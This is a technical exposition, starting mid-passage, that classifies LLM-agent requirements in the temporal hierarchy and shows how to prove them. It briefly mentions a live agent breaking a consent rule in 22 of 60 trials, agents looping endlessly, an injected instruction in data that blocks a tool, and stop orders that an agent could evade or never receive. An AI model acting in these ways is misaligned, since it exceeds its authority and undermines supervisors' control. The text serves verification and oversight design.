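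GF refund ∧ GF escalate presents a similar difficulty. The solution is to count an escalation only if a refund has occurred since the previous escalation. A run contains infinitely many such escalations exactly when it contains infinitely many refunds and infinitely many escalations, so one GF is enough.

The shop's full specification combines a safety rule with a recurrence rule. Every safety property is also a recurrence property, so by these closure results the whole specification is a recurrence property. Adding further safety or recurrence rules keeps it in that class.

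### Which classes contain which

The classes overlap by design. Manna and Pnueli compare them to the classes of formal languages, where every regular language is also context-free. The inclusions run as follows:

- Obligation contains safety and guarantee.
- Recurrence and persistence each contain obligation.
- Reactivity contains recurrence and persistence.

Only the middle line needs an argument. Once the agent has escalated, "the agent has escalated at some point" stays true forever. So F escalate is equivalent to both GF(O escalate) and FG(O escalate), which makes it both a recurrence property and a persistence property. Likewise, G ¬refund is equivalent to both forms with the past formula "no refund so far" in place of O escalate. Since the recurrence and persistence classes are each closed under "and" and "or", both also contain all obligation properties.

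Each inclusion is strict. The obligation example in the table, F request → F(answer ∧ O request), is not a safety property, because the run "request, idle, idle, …" violates it but has no bad prefix. It is not a guarantee property either, because the run that is idle forever satisfies it but has no good prefix, since after any prefix a request might still arrive and go unanswered.

For the classes higher up, the witness is FG idle, which is a persistence property but not a recurrence property. Suppose that it were R(Φ) for some Φ. We can then build a run that contradicts this:

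1. The run that is idle forever satisfies FG idle, so it has a prefix in Φ. Stop at that prefix and add a request.
2. Continue with idle steps. The new run also satisfies FG idle, so it has infinitely many prefixes in Φ. Stop at one that includes the added request, and add another request.
3. Repeat without end.

The resulting run has infinitely many prefixes in Φ, so it belongs to R(Φ). But it contains infinitely many requests, so it violates FG idle. Therefore no Φ makes R(Φ) equal to FG idle, and by duality GF ¬idle is a recurrence property but not a persistence property. Neither is an obligation property, because obligation properties belong to both classes.

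GF request → GF answer belongs to neither class, by nearly the same construction. On runs without answers it reduces to FG ¬request, so adding requests one at a time shows that it isn't R(Φ) for any Φ. If it were P(Φ), a run of endless requests without answers would have infinitely many prefixes outside Φ, because it violates the requirement. We can stop at one of these prefixes, add an answer, return to endless requests, and repeat. The limit satisfies the requirement but has infinitely many prefixes outside Φ, a contradiction.

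The obligation and reactivity classes each divide into further levels. A conjunction of n + 1 formulas of the form G pᵢ ∨ F qᵢ can express properties that no conjunction of n such formulas can, and the same holds for GF pᵢ ∨ FG qᵢ. Manna and Pnueli note that these levels seldom matter to someone writing a specification, because a specification is already a list of requirements joined by "and". One can check each conjunct separately.

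### Where recurrence and persistence overlap

Every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli state the converse, that any property in both classes is an obligation property, without proof. For properties that a finite automaton can recognise, the converse follows from tests they give later in their paper, based on work by Landweber and Wagner.

A *cycle* of a deterministic automaton is a set of nodes that a run can keep visiting forever. A cycle is good if the automaton accepts the runs that visit exactly those nodes infinitely often.

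- For a recurrence property, every cycle that contains a good cycle is also good.
- For a persistence property, every cycle inside a good cycle is also good.

Now suppose both conditions hold, and group together all nodes that can reach one another. If a group contains one good cycle, the cycle through the whole group is good, and so is every smaller cycle inside it. So the cycles in a group are either all good or all bad. A run that leaves a group can never return, and there are finitely many groups, so the run eventually stays in one of them forever. "The run enters this group" is a guarantee property, and "the run never leaves this group after entering it" is a safety property. The whole property is a finite combination of such statements, so it is an obligation property.

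Manna and Pnueli state the result for arbitrary sets of runs, which is too broad. One counterexample is the requirement that a run opens with some finite number n of requests before any other event, and that the total number of refunds is even and no greater than n. Let Φ contain the logs in which the opening block of requests is over and the refunds so far meet the condition. The requirement equals both R(Φ) and P(Φ), since the number of refunds either stops changing or exceeds n. Each refund up to the nth reverses the verdict, however long the agent waits between refunds, and n has no upper limit. A combination of m safety and guarantee properties can follow only m such reversals, so no finite combination can express the requirement. An automaton for it would need unlimited memory to store n. For requirements written in linear temporal logic, the overlap of recurrence and persistence is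 exactly the obligation class.

### Borel levels and automata

Safety properties are the closed sets of runs in the topology of the previous section. Their complements, the guarantee properties, are the *open* sets. If a run is in an open set, so is every run that shares a long enough prefix with it.

A recurrence property is a countable intersection of open sets, which is called a G_δ set. For example, GF escalate means that the agent escalates at least once, at least twice, at least three times, and so on. Each of these requirements is a guarantee property, so it is an open set. GF escalate is their intersection. Dually, FG idle is the union of the closed sets "always idle from step 0", "always idle from step 1" and so on. A countable union of closed sets is called an F_σ set. Open, closed, G_δ and F_σ sets make up the lowest levels of the *Borel hierarchy*, which ranks sets by how many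 rounds of countable union and intersection they require.

Each class also corresponds to a type of automaton. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, lists these types on its page *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*. The table combines this documentation with Manna and Pnueli's results.

| Class | Sets of runs | Automata that recognise it |
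|---|---|---|
| Safety | closed | every infinite path is accepting, so only a missing arrow can cause rejection |
| Guarantee | open | after the first accepting node, the automaton accepts whatever follows |
| Obligation | finite Boolean combinations of open sets | deterministic, and each group of mutually reachable nodes is all accepting or all rejecting |
| Recurrence | G_δ | deterministic Büchi: the path visits accepting nodes infinitely often |
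| Persistence | F_σ | deterministic co-Büchi: the path visits rejecting nodes only finitely often |
| Reactivity | finite Boolean combinations of G_δ sets | nondeterministic Büchi |

The construction that adds requests endlessly explains why no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise FG idle. Such an automaton accepts R(Φ), where Φ is the set of logs that lead it to an accepting node.

Every property that a finite automaton recognises is a reactivity property, so the hierarchy needs no class above it. This includes some properties that linear temporal logic cannot express, such as "every second step is idle". Every formula in that logic is equivalent to one in the canonical reactivity form. For decades this theorem had little practical use, because the known ways of rewriting a formula could make it vastly longer. Esparza and colleagues found a direct method that makes the formula at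 most exponentially longer. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, report that the best-performing tools for generating controllers from linear temporal logic formulas now rely on this method.

### In what sense the two classifications are orthogonal

Manna and Pnueli claim that their classification and the safety–liveness one are "in some sense" orthogonal, and Chang and colleagues repeat the claim three years later. The idea is that each class other than safety contains both liveness and non-liveness properties. For example, F escalate is a guarantee property and also a liveness property, because it has no bad prefixes. ¬refund U authenticate is also a guarantee property, since an authentication with no refund before it is enough to satisfy it, but it has bad prefixes and so isn't a liveness property. Among recurrence properties,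 the settlement rule is a liveness property, but the shop's full specification is not.

The precise result refines the Alpern–Schneider decomposition. If κ is any of the five classes other than safety, every property in κ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property *that also belongs to κ*. The proof uses the same two parts as before. The liveness part is the union of the original property and the set of runs with a bad prefix, and that set is a guarantee property. All five classes contain the guarantee properties and are closed under union, so the liveness part is also in κ.

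The liveness part of ¬refund U authenticate is F(authenticate ∨ refund), which is a guarantee property. The liveness part of the shop's full specification is a recurrence property. It requires that either every request gets an answer or, at some point, a refund happens without authentication.

The liveness part can fall into a lower class than the original property. For example, G ¬refund ∧ F escalate requires the agent to escalate at some point and never issue a refund. This is an obligation property, but neither a safety nor a guarantee property. Its bad prefixes are those that contain a refund, so its liveness part is F(escalate ∨ refund), which is a guarantee property. Such a drop doesn't follow from the theorem, though, and the liveness part of the shop's specification is still a recurrence property that is not an obligation property.

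The words "in some sense" are also needed because the two classifications are not independent within the safety class. The only safety property that is also a liveness property is the set of all runs.

### Finding the class of a formula

Once a formula is rewritten so that negation applies only to basic statements, its temporal operators give a first indication of its class. If they are only G, W and X, the formula describes a safety property. If they are only F, U and X, it describes a guarantee property. Safety formulas inside F or U give persistence, and guarantee formulas inside G or W give recurrence. The settlement rule becomes G(¬request ∨ F answer), a guarantee formula inside a G, which confirms that it is a recurrence property.

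Classifying a formula by its outermost operators alone can easily give the wrong class. Weinhuber and colleagues give the example FG(F a), which looks like persistence but is equivalent to the recurrence formula GF a, because "a will happen again" can hold from some point on only if a happens infinitely often. A subtler example from Esparza and colleagues is FG(a U b). From some point on, the U requires b to occur at or after every position, so b must occur infinitely often. U and W are then equivalent, so the formula becomes GF b ∧ FG(a W b), which combines a recurrence requirement with a persistence requirement.

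A formula can also belong to a lower class than its shape suggests. For example, ¬refund U (G ¬refund) contains a U but is equivalent to G ¬refund. Every property in a class can be written as a formula of the matching shape, but a given formula for that property may have a different shape.

A reliable classification therefore has to be based on the set of runs rather than the formula's text. Spot uses automata to compute the class and gives each formula the most specific of seven labels that applies. Six are the classes of the hierarchy, and the seventh is a class at the bottom for properties that are both safety and guarantee properties, such as request ∧ X authenticate, which depends only on the first two events. For a U b, Spot prints "guarantee" and can also list the four larger classes that contain it.

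Tests for classes higher in the hierarchy take more computation. Spot's *Algorithms related to the temporal hierarchy* describes the default test for obligation, which converts the formula's automaton into a deterministic one of the obligation type and checks whether the two accept the same runs. If they do not, the formula is not an obligation. The test for recurrence takes the most computation. It can involve making the automaton deterministic with a more complicated acceptance condition, then trying to turn the result into a deterministic Büchi automaton. Persistence needs no separate theory, because a formula describes a persistence property exactly when its negation describes a recurrence property.

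Spot's hierarchy page applies the classifier to 55 specification patterns, templates for common requirements that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998.

| Most specific class | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| Safety | 37 |
| Recurrence | 12 |
| Obligation | 2 |
| Reactivity | 2 |
| Guarantee | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 |

Two thirds of the published patterns are safety properties, and all but three are recurrence properties in the wide sense, so deterministic Büchi automata can recognise them. These figures count templates, not how often engineers use them. Still, the preference for safety seems to come from what people want to specify rather than from the logic, because randomly generated formulas don't show it. Of the 200 random formulas classified on the same page, 44 are safety only and 46 are guarantee only, whereas safety patterns outnumber guarantee patterns by 37 to 1 in the published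 set.

The single persistence pattern shows why it is worth running the check. With the refund agent's events filled in, it is

G ¬request ∨ F(request ∧ (¬refund W authenticate)).

Because of the F, the formula is true if at least one request is followed by no refund before authentication, so it is weaker than the ordering rule it resembles. In the run "request, refund, request, idle, idle, …", the agent refunds an unauthenticated customer, but the second request makes the formula true. Any prefix can be extended in the same way, with a request followed by idling forever, so the formula has no bad prefixes and is a liveness property. To make the rule apply from the first request, one can write ¬request W (request ∧ (¬refund W authenticate)), which has W as its only temporal operator and is a safety property.

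## Which class common agent requirements fall into

We place a requirement in the hierarchy by asking what we can determine from a finite log. From such a log, we can detect any violation of a safety property and confirm any success of a guarantee property. In the higher classes, the verdict may depend on the whole infinite run.

The table classifies twelve requirements on agents. Some involve events the refund agent lacks, such as deleting an account, and some refer to facts recorded in the state, such as the total refunded so far. The abbreviation *act* stands for anything the agent itself does, so it excludes idle steps and messages from people.

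| Requirement | Formula | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts only within its authorised scope | G(act → authorised) | safety | The first action outside the scope breaks it |
| No refund before authentication | ¬refund W authenticate | safety | The first unauthenticated refund breaks it |
| Every deletion needs its own confirmation beforehand | (¬delete W confirm) ∧ G(delete → X(¬delete W confirm)) | safety | A deletion without a new confirmation breaks it |
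| Refunds never total more than 500 euros | G(total ≤ 500) | safety | The payment that exceeds the cap breaks it |
| After a compliance check, the file never changes | G(check → G ¬edit) | safety | The first later edit breaks it |
| The agent delivers a report | F report | guarantee | One delivery is enough |
| If an incident ever occurs, a report follows | F incident → F(report ∧ O incident) | obligation | Either no incident occurs (safety) or a later report does (guarantee) |
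| Every request gets a refund or an escalation | G(request → F answer) | recurrence | Each new request needs a later answer |
| The agent keeps checking in | GF checkin | recurrence | Another check-in must always follow |
| Retries come to an end | FG ¬retry | persistence | Any finite number is allowed, then none |
| If a tool stays available from some point on, the agent keeps making progress | FG available → GF progress | recurrence | Equivalent to GF(¬available ∨ progress) |
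| If a tool is available again and again, the agent keeps making progress | GF available → GF progress | reactivity | Neither recurrence nor persistence covers it |

Small changes in wording can move a requirement to another class. "At most three retries" is a safety property, because the fourth retry breaks it. If the incident rule must cover each incident, it becomes G(incident → F report), a recurrence property. A check-in "every hour" is a safety property because it has a deadline.

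The two tool requirements correspond to weak and strong fairness. Suppose a payment service goes down every few minutes and comes back each time, forever. An agent that never makes progress satisfies the weak requirement, because the service never stays up permanently, but violates the strong one.

The examples in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) are mostly safety properties. They include "do not ship until payment is confirmed", "no transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation" and a daily spending limit. Another example requires a customer-service agent always to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before any further conversation. If this only restricts the order of events, it can be written as ¬converse W greet, a safety property. If the greeting must also happen, U replaces W and the formula expresses a guarantee property. In both cases, the program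 or person labelling the events has to judge whether a greeting is warm, because the formula doesn't check this.

Real rules also depend on data. The safety example in *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with runtime enforcement, requires a lookup of the *same* reservation before every cancellation. The authentication rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* requires that the user lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that the user owns it, so authenticating one customer does not cover another customer's order. The temporal logic introduced earlier has no variables for users or reservations, but the classes still apply because they are defined for sets of runs, whatever language describes them. Both rules are safety properties because a single wrong call breaks them.

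Finishing a task is a guarantee property only if nothing can undo the result. Delivering a report qualifies, but cancelling a reservation does not, because a later action can restore it. *Soteria* calls an execution useful if the environment at its end reflects the intended outcome. For an agent that keeps working, the closest formula to this condition is FG cancelled, a persistence property. An agent that cancels the reservation and then books it again would still satisfy F cancelled.

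### Three readings of a stop command

If we add an event *stop* to the refund agent's list to represent a supervisor's order to stop, "The agent stops when told to" has at least three readings.

| Reading | Formula | Class | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | G(stop → G ¬act) | safety | stop, refund, idle, idle, … |
| After at most two more steps | G(stop → XXX G ¬act) | safety | stop, idle, idle, refund, idle, idle, … |
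| Eventually and for good | G(stop → FG ¬act) | persistence | stop, refund, idle, refund, idle, and so on |

Under the "at once" reading, the first action after the order is a violation, even if it only records a payment the agent has already made. The deadline version allows this kind of cleanup. It is still a safety property, because any action from the third step onwards violates it.

The "eventually and for good" reading has no bad prefixes. An agent that pays a thousand more refunds after the order may still stop later, so a log can't prove that it disobeyed. A log that contains the order can't prove that it obeyed either, because the agent may start paying refunds again after any pause. A supervisor who wants to detect disobedience from a log needs one of the two safety readings.

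Leaving out "for good" makes the requirement even weaker. The formula G(stop → F ¬act) seems to mean "after a stop order, the agent eventually stops acting", but it holds on every run because F includes the present and the step with the stop order contains no action. Replacing F with XF helps only slightly, since a single idle step after the order then satisfies the formula and the agent can resume acting.

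The supervisor may also want to restart the agent. With an event *resume*, the "at once" reading becomes G(stop → (¬act W resume)), which is still a safety property. The eventual reading becomes

G(stop → (F resume ∨ FG ¬act)).

A run satisfies this requirement if a resume order follows every stop order, or if the agent eventually stops acting permanently. The first alternative is a recurrence property and the second is a persistence property. Their union is a reactivity property that is neither a recurrence nor a persistence property.

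### Thirty properties under six labels

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) offers a larger set of requirements to classify. It models a *host agent*, which divides a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. A second model describes the life cycle of one sub-task, with states such as READY, DISPATCHING, IN PROGRESS and COMPLETED. The current version lists 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle.

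Most of the formulas are in CTL, the logic for trees. A typical one is AG(p → AF q), which means that whenever p holds on any branch, q eventually follows on every branch from there. When p and q describe single states, an agent satisfies this formula exactly when all its runs satisfy G(p → F q). AX similarly corresponds to X here, so we can classify 28 of the 30 properties as sets of runs.

| Label in the paper | Number | Form | Class |
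|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | G(p → F q) | recurrence |
| Completeness | 1 | G(p → F q) | recurrence |
| Fairness | 2 | G(p → F q) | recurrence |
| Safety | 10 | G applied to a condition on one state or two successive states | safety |
| Transition constraints | 3 | G(p → X q) | safety |
| Reachability | 2 | EF q | not a set of runs |

Fifteen properties under three labels therefore have the same response form. One of them requires a separate response for each sub-task in a plan, but a conjunction of finitely many response requirements is still a recurrence property.

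The labels do convey what each rule is for. The two fairness properties require other agents and tool servers to respond to every call, so they are assumptions about the host agent's environment. The completeness formula is weaker than its label. Allegrini and colleagues define completeness as finding a valid plan whenever one exists, but the formula requires only that every request eventually lead to a plan or a clarification of what the user wants. A host agent that always asks for clarification and never plans would satisfy it.

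The property "A sub-task cannot remain indefinitely in AWAITING DEPENDENCY" sounds like a prohibition, but it is a liveness property. Its formula is equivalent to GF(state ≠ AWAITING DEPENDENCY), which has no bad prefixes because a sub-task may still leave that state however long it has waited. An earlier version of the paper listed the property under safety, but the current version lists it under liveness.

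Another property, G(p → F q), requires the host agent to aggregate the results (q) once every sub-task has returned a result (p). If p stays true after the last result arrives, the formula applies again at every later step, so it requires aggregation infinitely often. This response form works best when p is an event, such as the arrival of the last result, rather than a lasting condition.

The life-cycle rules are also not machine closed. One requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to reach IN PROGRESS eventually, and another makes CANCELED permanent. A user can cancel "at various points", and none of the paper's safety formulas or transition constraints rules out cancellation during DISPATCHING. A sub-task canceled then can never reach IN PROGRESS. The refund agent had the same problem when it had escalated a case but still owed a refund. Accepting the end states as further outcomes would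 repair the DISPATCHING rule, and the paper does this in its rule that every created sub-task eventually terminates.

None of the 30 is a persistence property. If we use the classes as a checklist, as Manna and Pnueli suggest, we have to ask whether retries must end. The formulas don't guarantee that they do. The termination rule requires every created sub-task to reach COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED, but the formulas make only ERROR and CANCELED permanent. A sub-task could therefore go from COMPLETED to FAILED and back to COMPLETED through a retry, forever. COMPLETED is clearly meant to be final, and adding a formula that makes it permanent would rule out this loop.

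### What an agent could do

The two reachability properties concern possible futures. One, written EF reply, requires that a reply to the user be "always possible". No set of runs can express either this or "the agent can always still escalate", because a run contains only the options taken.

EF reply is also weaker than the wording "always possible", because it requires only that some branch from the start lead to a reply. "Always possible" would be AG EF reply, which requires such a branch from every point the agent can reach. A single log that contains a reply proves EF reply, but no collection of logs proves AG EF reply, because the agent might reach a dead end that nobody has observed.

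Possibility requirements also arise from ordinary tasks. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (2026), a user asks an agent to check some transactions and update a password only if a transaction looks suspicious. The update must remain reachable after the check, which we can write as AG(check → EF update). F update would be wrong because it would require the agent to change the password even if it found nothing suspicious. If a malicious instruction hidden in the data tells the agent to avoid all tools, the update may no longer be reachable. A language model proposes such requirements from a fixed list of types, and trusted code translates them into CTL.

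"The agent can always be stopped" has a similar form, AG EF stopped. But EF requires only that some branch lead to a stopped state, and the agent, rather than the supervisor, may choose which branch to follow. The "at once" rule, G(stop → G ¬act), constrains the agent directly, though an agent satisfies it trivially if no stop order can get through. A supervisor therefore needs both the rule and a reliable way to deliver the order.

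CTL also changes the meaning of stopping "eventually and for good". The obvious translation is AG(stop → AF AG ¬act). Suppose an agent idles after a stop order but may, at any later step, escalate one last time before idling forever. All its runs satisfy G(stop → FG ¬act). But the CTL formula is false, because on the run where the agent only idles, a last escalation remains possible at every step, so it never reaches a state from which it can no longer act. The CTL formula is stricter, and perhaps better for a supervisor who wants to be sure that the agent has finished.

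### Requirements that compare runs

Aarhus University's *Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides, lists three security policies that sound similar but belong in different places:

- "No public output after secret input" is a safety property.
- "Output to the public channel must be copied to the secret channel" is a recurrence property if the copy may come at any later time.
- "Public output does not depend on secret input" is not a set of runs.

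We can tell that an agent's decision depends on a particular input only by comparing runs. Suppose the refund agent can read a note about the customer's health, but the shop forbids the note to influence refunds. Two customers send the same request about the same kind of order, and only one has a note. The agent refunds one and escalates the other. Each run looks fine by itself, but the difference between them suggests that the note influenced the decision.

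No set of runs can express the rule. Suppose a property P did. An agent with only one possible run meets the rule, because it has no second run to differ from the first. This holds whatever the run is, so every run is in P. Every agent would then satisfy P, including one that discriminates by health.

A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on a whole set of runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes the classic example, *noninterference*, which requires that a low-security observer see the same thing as if a high-security user had not acted. Logics such as HyperLTL can express hyperproperties because their formulas can refer to several runs at once.

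Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply the idea to agents that call tools. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why. Their rule requires the assistant to disclose the same information in any two runs with the same ordinary inputs and the same free and busy times, even if the reasons in the calendar differ. They call the rule a *2-safety* hyperproperty because finite prefixes of two runs are enough to prove a violation, whereas an ordinary safety property needs a finite prefix of only one.

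They also examine rules about the user's intent, the path by which data reached an output, consent and delegated authority. These are all safety properties of single runs, though a violation may combine several actions that are harmless separately. In 22 of 60 trials, a live agent broke a consent rule by combining such actions, and a guard that tracked the combination eliminated the failure. No guard that looks at one run at a time can eliminate violations of the purpose rule without also flagging compliant runs. When nine language models judged the actions in a violating pair of runs one by one, they approved almost all of them, but the same models flagged the violation when they saw both runs together.

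Two runs of a real language model may differ only because the model chooses its words at random, so a single differing pair doesn't prove a leak. Pandey and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement for such agents, that the hidden reasons must not change the probabilities of the possible disclosures.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In discussions of AI, "safety" usually means preventing harm, but the technical term refers only to the form of a requirement. Allegrini and colleagues use the word in both senses, first to mean preventing harmful consequences of an agent's actions, such as a trade that loses a lot of money, and later as a label for formulas.

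A requirement can concern safety in the everyday sense and still be a liveness property when the harm comes from a failure to act. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the battery in a new phone is smoking. The shop requires the agent to pass every such report to a human, which is G(hazard → F escalate). This may be the most important rule for preventing harm, but it is a liveness property, so an agent that ignores the report may still satisfy every technical safety property on the shop's list. The rule would become a safety property only if it set a time limit on the escalation.

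Security requirements can also be liveness properties. Allegrini and colleagues require the host agent to eventually work out what each user wants, partly to prevent an attack that stalls it with endless ambiguity. Conversely, "give your identification number before any further conversation" is a safety property in the technical sense, even when violating it would harm nobody.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes temporal logic as "the language of safety properties". This is too narrow if "safety" has its technical meaning, since the same logic also expresses liveness. If the word has its everyday meaning, the description is too broad, because breaking the rule about the health note can harm a customer and linear temporal logic cannot express that rule.

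## Proving safety and liveness before deployment

Testing can't establish that an agent meets a requirement on every run, but a proof can. To prove a safety property, it is enough to show that no permitted step violates it. A liveness proof must also show that the agent makes progress.

Both proofs need a description of how the agent works. We can describe the ordinary program that surrounds the language model and limits what the model may do at each step, though nobody can write down what the model will choose. Suppose the shop's program keeps three flags, *authenticated*, *confirmed* and *paid*, all off at the start. It also keeps a counter n of the steps left for the open case.

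| Event | Permitted when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| request | always | opens a case with n = 10, unless one is already open |
| authenticate | always | switches on *authenticated* |
| confirm | *authenticated* is on | switches on *confirmed* |
| refund | a case is open and *confirmed* is on | switches on *paid* and closes the case |
| escalate | always | closes any open case |
| idle | always | none |

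After a case opens, each step that leaves it open lowers n by 1. When n is 0, the program overrides the table and escalates at the next step. Otherwise, any permitted event may come next, even a poor choice. Anything we prove therefore holds for any language model inside this program, including one that an attacker has manipulated.

### Inductive invariants

An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every state the agent can reach. We can prove one without listing those states by checking that it holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. A condition that passes both checks is an *inductive invariant*. Manna and Pnueli point out that induction over the length of the run justifies the method, but someone using it only has to make the two checks.

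In this model the authentication rule is the condition paid → authenticated, which is an invariant but isn't inductive. In a state with an open case, n = 5, *confirmed* on and the other two flags off, the condition holds because the agent has paid nothing. But the program checks only *confirmed* before permitting a refund, and a refund from this state would break the condition. The agent can never reach this state, but the step check covers every state that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones.

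The remedy is to prove something stronger:

(paid → authenticated) ∧ (confirmed → authenticated).

This holds at the start, when all flags are off. A confirm step requires *authenticated*, so it preserves the new clause. A refund requires *confirmed*, which implies *authenticated* by the new clause, so it preserves the old clause. No other event switches on *paid* or *confirmed*, and nothing switches off *authenticated*.

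The model has 96 conceivable states, because each of the eight flag settings can occur with no open case or with any of eleven values of n. The original condition holds in 72 of these states and the strengthened one in 60, but the agent can reach only 48. An inductive invariant can also hold in unreachable states, as long as no permitted step leads from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't.

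The hard part is finding the extra clause and proving that it works. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can prove the correctness of specifications in TLA+. On a target about database transactions, GPT-6 Astra proposed an invariant and proved that it held at the start and implied the desired result. It tested the invariant on simulated executions instead of proving that every action preserves it. Such executions visit only reachable states, so they can show that a condition isn't an invariant but can't expose the problem we saw with paid → authenticated.

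### Ranking functions

The strengthened invariant doesn't help prove the settlement rule, because an agent that idles forever preserves it. To prove G(request → F answer), we need a *ranking function*, which assigns each state a natural number that decreases with every step until the agent answers. A natural number can't decrease forever, so the agent must eventually answer.

Here the counter n is the ranking function. It starts at 10, every step without an answer lowers it, and at 0 the program escalates. The argument also relies on the invariant n ≥ 0. If n could become −1, the program's test for 0 would fail and n could keep falling forever.

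A rank can also be a pair of numbers, compared by the first entry and then, if those are equal, by the second. Suppose a customer may extend the claim with new items up to three times per case, and each extension gives the agent a new allowance of steps, as large as the new list requires. The counter n can now rise, but the pair (extensions left, n) still falls at every step, because an extension lowers its first entry. Such pairs cannot keep falling forever, so an answer always comes, although nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take.

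Alpern and Schneider derived these two methods from the property's Büchi automaton, provided the automaton is deterministic. Their proof attaches an invariant to each node, describing the program states possible when the automaton is at that node. The proof must then rule out the two ways the automaton can reject a run. The invariants show that the automaton never reads an event for which it has no transition. A ranking function shows that it can't stay forever in a group of mutually reachable, non-accepting nodes, because the rank falls with every step inside the group.

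Invariants are enough to prove a safety property because its automaton has no troublesome group of nodes. The automaton for a liveness property has no missing arrows, but the ranking argument still depends on the invariants. The settlement rule has one troublesome group, the single node "a request is waiting", and n has to decrease only while the automaton is at that node.

Checking a ranking function is easier than finding one, so some tools use a language model to propose candidates. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), a verifier checks that the model's candidates decrease and stay non-negative. One plausible candidate fails because its components can become negative in the program being analyzed.

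Ranking functions for agents are usually counters in the surrounding code. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that a loop of drafting and criticism halts within a fixed number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, even an adversarial one. The proof uses only the round counter and an unconditional stop at the maximum, so it does not depend on the model's behaviour, but it also does not show that the last draft is any good. The paper dropped an earlier claim that the drafts themselves converge and offers a weaker version as an empirical conjecture.

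### Searching the state graph

For a finite model, a *model checker* can replace the human proof with a search. It treats the states as points in a graph and the permitted steps as arrows.

To check a safety property, a model checker searches for a path from the start state to a bad state. Suppose a programmer forgets the condition on *confirm*. The search then finds "request, confirm, refund", a three-step counterexample that anyone can replay. If the search covers every reachable state without finding a bad one, the property holds.

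For liveness, the checker looks for a reachable cycle that avoids the goal, because no single state violates a liveness property. Suppose the program resets n to 10 whenever the customer repeats the request. A second "request" then leads back to the state reached after the first, and the program can repeat this loop forever without answering. This counterexample is called a *lasso*, and it can be described finitely by a stem that leads to the state and a loop that returns to it. Every violation of F answer in a finite graph yields a lasso, because an infinite run must revisit some state, and the steps between the two visits form the loop.

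The model must keep enough detail. If we leave out n to make the graph smaller, the checker reports an endless loop of idle steps that the real program can't follow. Leaving out n doesn't invalidate the proof of the authentication rule, which doesn't involve n.

### Fairness assumptions

So far the program could escalate by itself. Now suppose it has to escalate through a ticketing service that may fail to reply. When that happens, the step counts as idle and the program tries again. At n = 0 the agent may then idle forever, and the model checker finds this loop. No change to the program can remove the loop, because the service's failure to reply would be the cause.

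The usual answer is to prove the settlement rule under the fairness assumption that a tool called again and again eventually replies (GF call → GF reply). The checker then ignores loops that contain calls but no reply. The ranking rule also lets the rank stay level while the agent waits, provided that the rank never rises, that a reply lowers it or reaches the goal, and that the agent keeps calling until a reply comes.

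Weak fairness is enough if the agent calls at every step from some point on, but an agent that pauses between attempts needs strong fairness. The *TLAPS-Bench* liveness target that GPT-6 Astra attempted uses both. It requires every processor to keep making progress, and assumes weak fairness for ordinary steps but strong fairness for acquiring locks, since a lock may become free many times and be taken by another processor each time. GPT-6 Astra proved the inductive invariant but did not finish proving the liveness theorem built on it. Tools are also weaker for liveness, and *TLA-Verus* (2026) notes that TLA+'s interactive prover has only limited support for it.

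An assumption can also be too weak to support the intended proof. For example, "the service eventually replies" allows a service that replies with an error every time. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses this problem for automatically generated robot supervisors. Earlier methods assumed that every activated capability eventually returns some outcome, success or failure, and aborted on failure. A supervisor that retries needs more careful liveness conditions, because a capability could fail on every attempt and still satisfy the assumption, while the robot never reaches its goal.

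A language model that may escalate at every step might still never do so, so it is risky to assume fairness of the model as well. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, use an assumption of this sort for FireWire, a standard for connecting devices. Two devices competing to lead the network each choose a short or a long wait and try again if they chose alike. Fairness excludes the run in which they choose alike forever, which is reasonable if the choices are independent coin tosses. But a language model's choices depend on the conversation so far, and a long record of idling may make further idling more likely. If the chance of escalation is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, escalation is always possible, but the probability that it never happens is one half.

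A counter in the code is much better evidence that an agent will stop than an assumption about the model, but it has to cover the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how agents repeat model and tool calls endlessly when no effective limit covers the feedback path. The common frameworks provide such limits, and LangChain's documentation warns that disabling its cap may cause infinite loops.

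### Turning a liveness check into a safety check

Many verification tools can search only for bad states. Biere, Artho and Schuppan found a way to use them for liveness by making "the run has entered a goal-free loop" a condition on a single state. Adapted to the settlement rule, the translation works as follows:

1. Add a second copy of the state's variables, empty at first.
2. At any step with a case open, allow the model to save the current state in the copy, once only. The search tries every possible moment for this.
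3. Add a flag that switches on if an answer comes after the save.
4. Call a state bad if it equals the saved copy and the flag is still off.

The paths to a bad state are exactly the lassos with no answer in their loop. In the version of the program that resets n, the checker saves the state after the first request, reaches the same state again after the second and reports the error. Each fairness assumption of the form "this happens infinitely often" requires a flag that records whether it happened within the loop, and the state counts as bad only if all these flags are on.

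The translation enlarges the state space. A system with N reachable states can grow to 2N(N + 1), so the refund agent's 48 states become at most 4,704, and each fairness flag can double the number again. Biere and colleagues compared the translation with ordinary liveness checking on the FireWire protocol. For a correct model with four devices of two ports each, the translation needed 36 rounds of search instead of 129, but took 1,376 seconds instead of 357. Its advantages are that it gives the shortest counterexamples and works with tools whose algorithms the user can't change.

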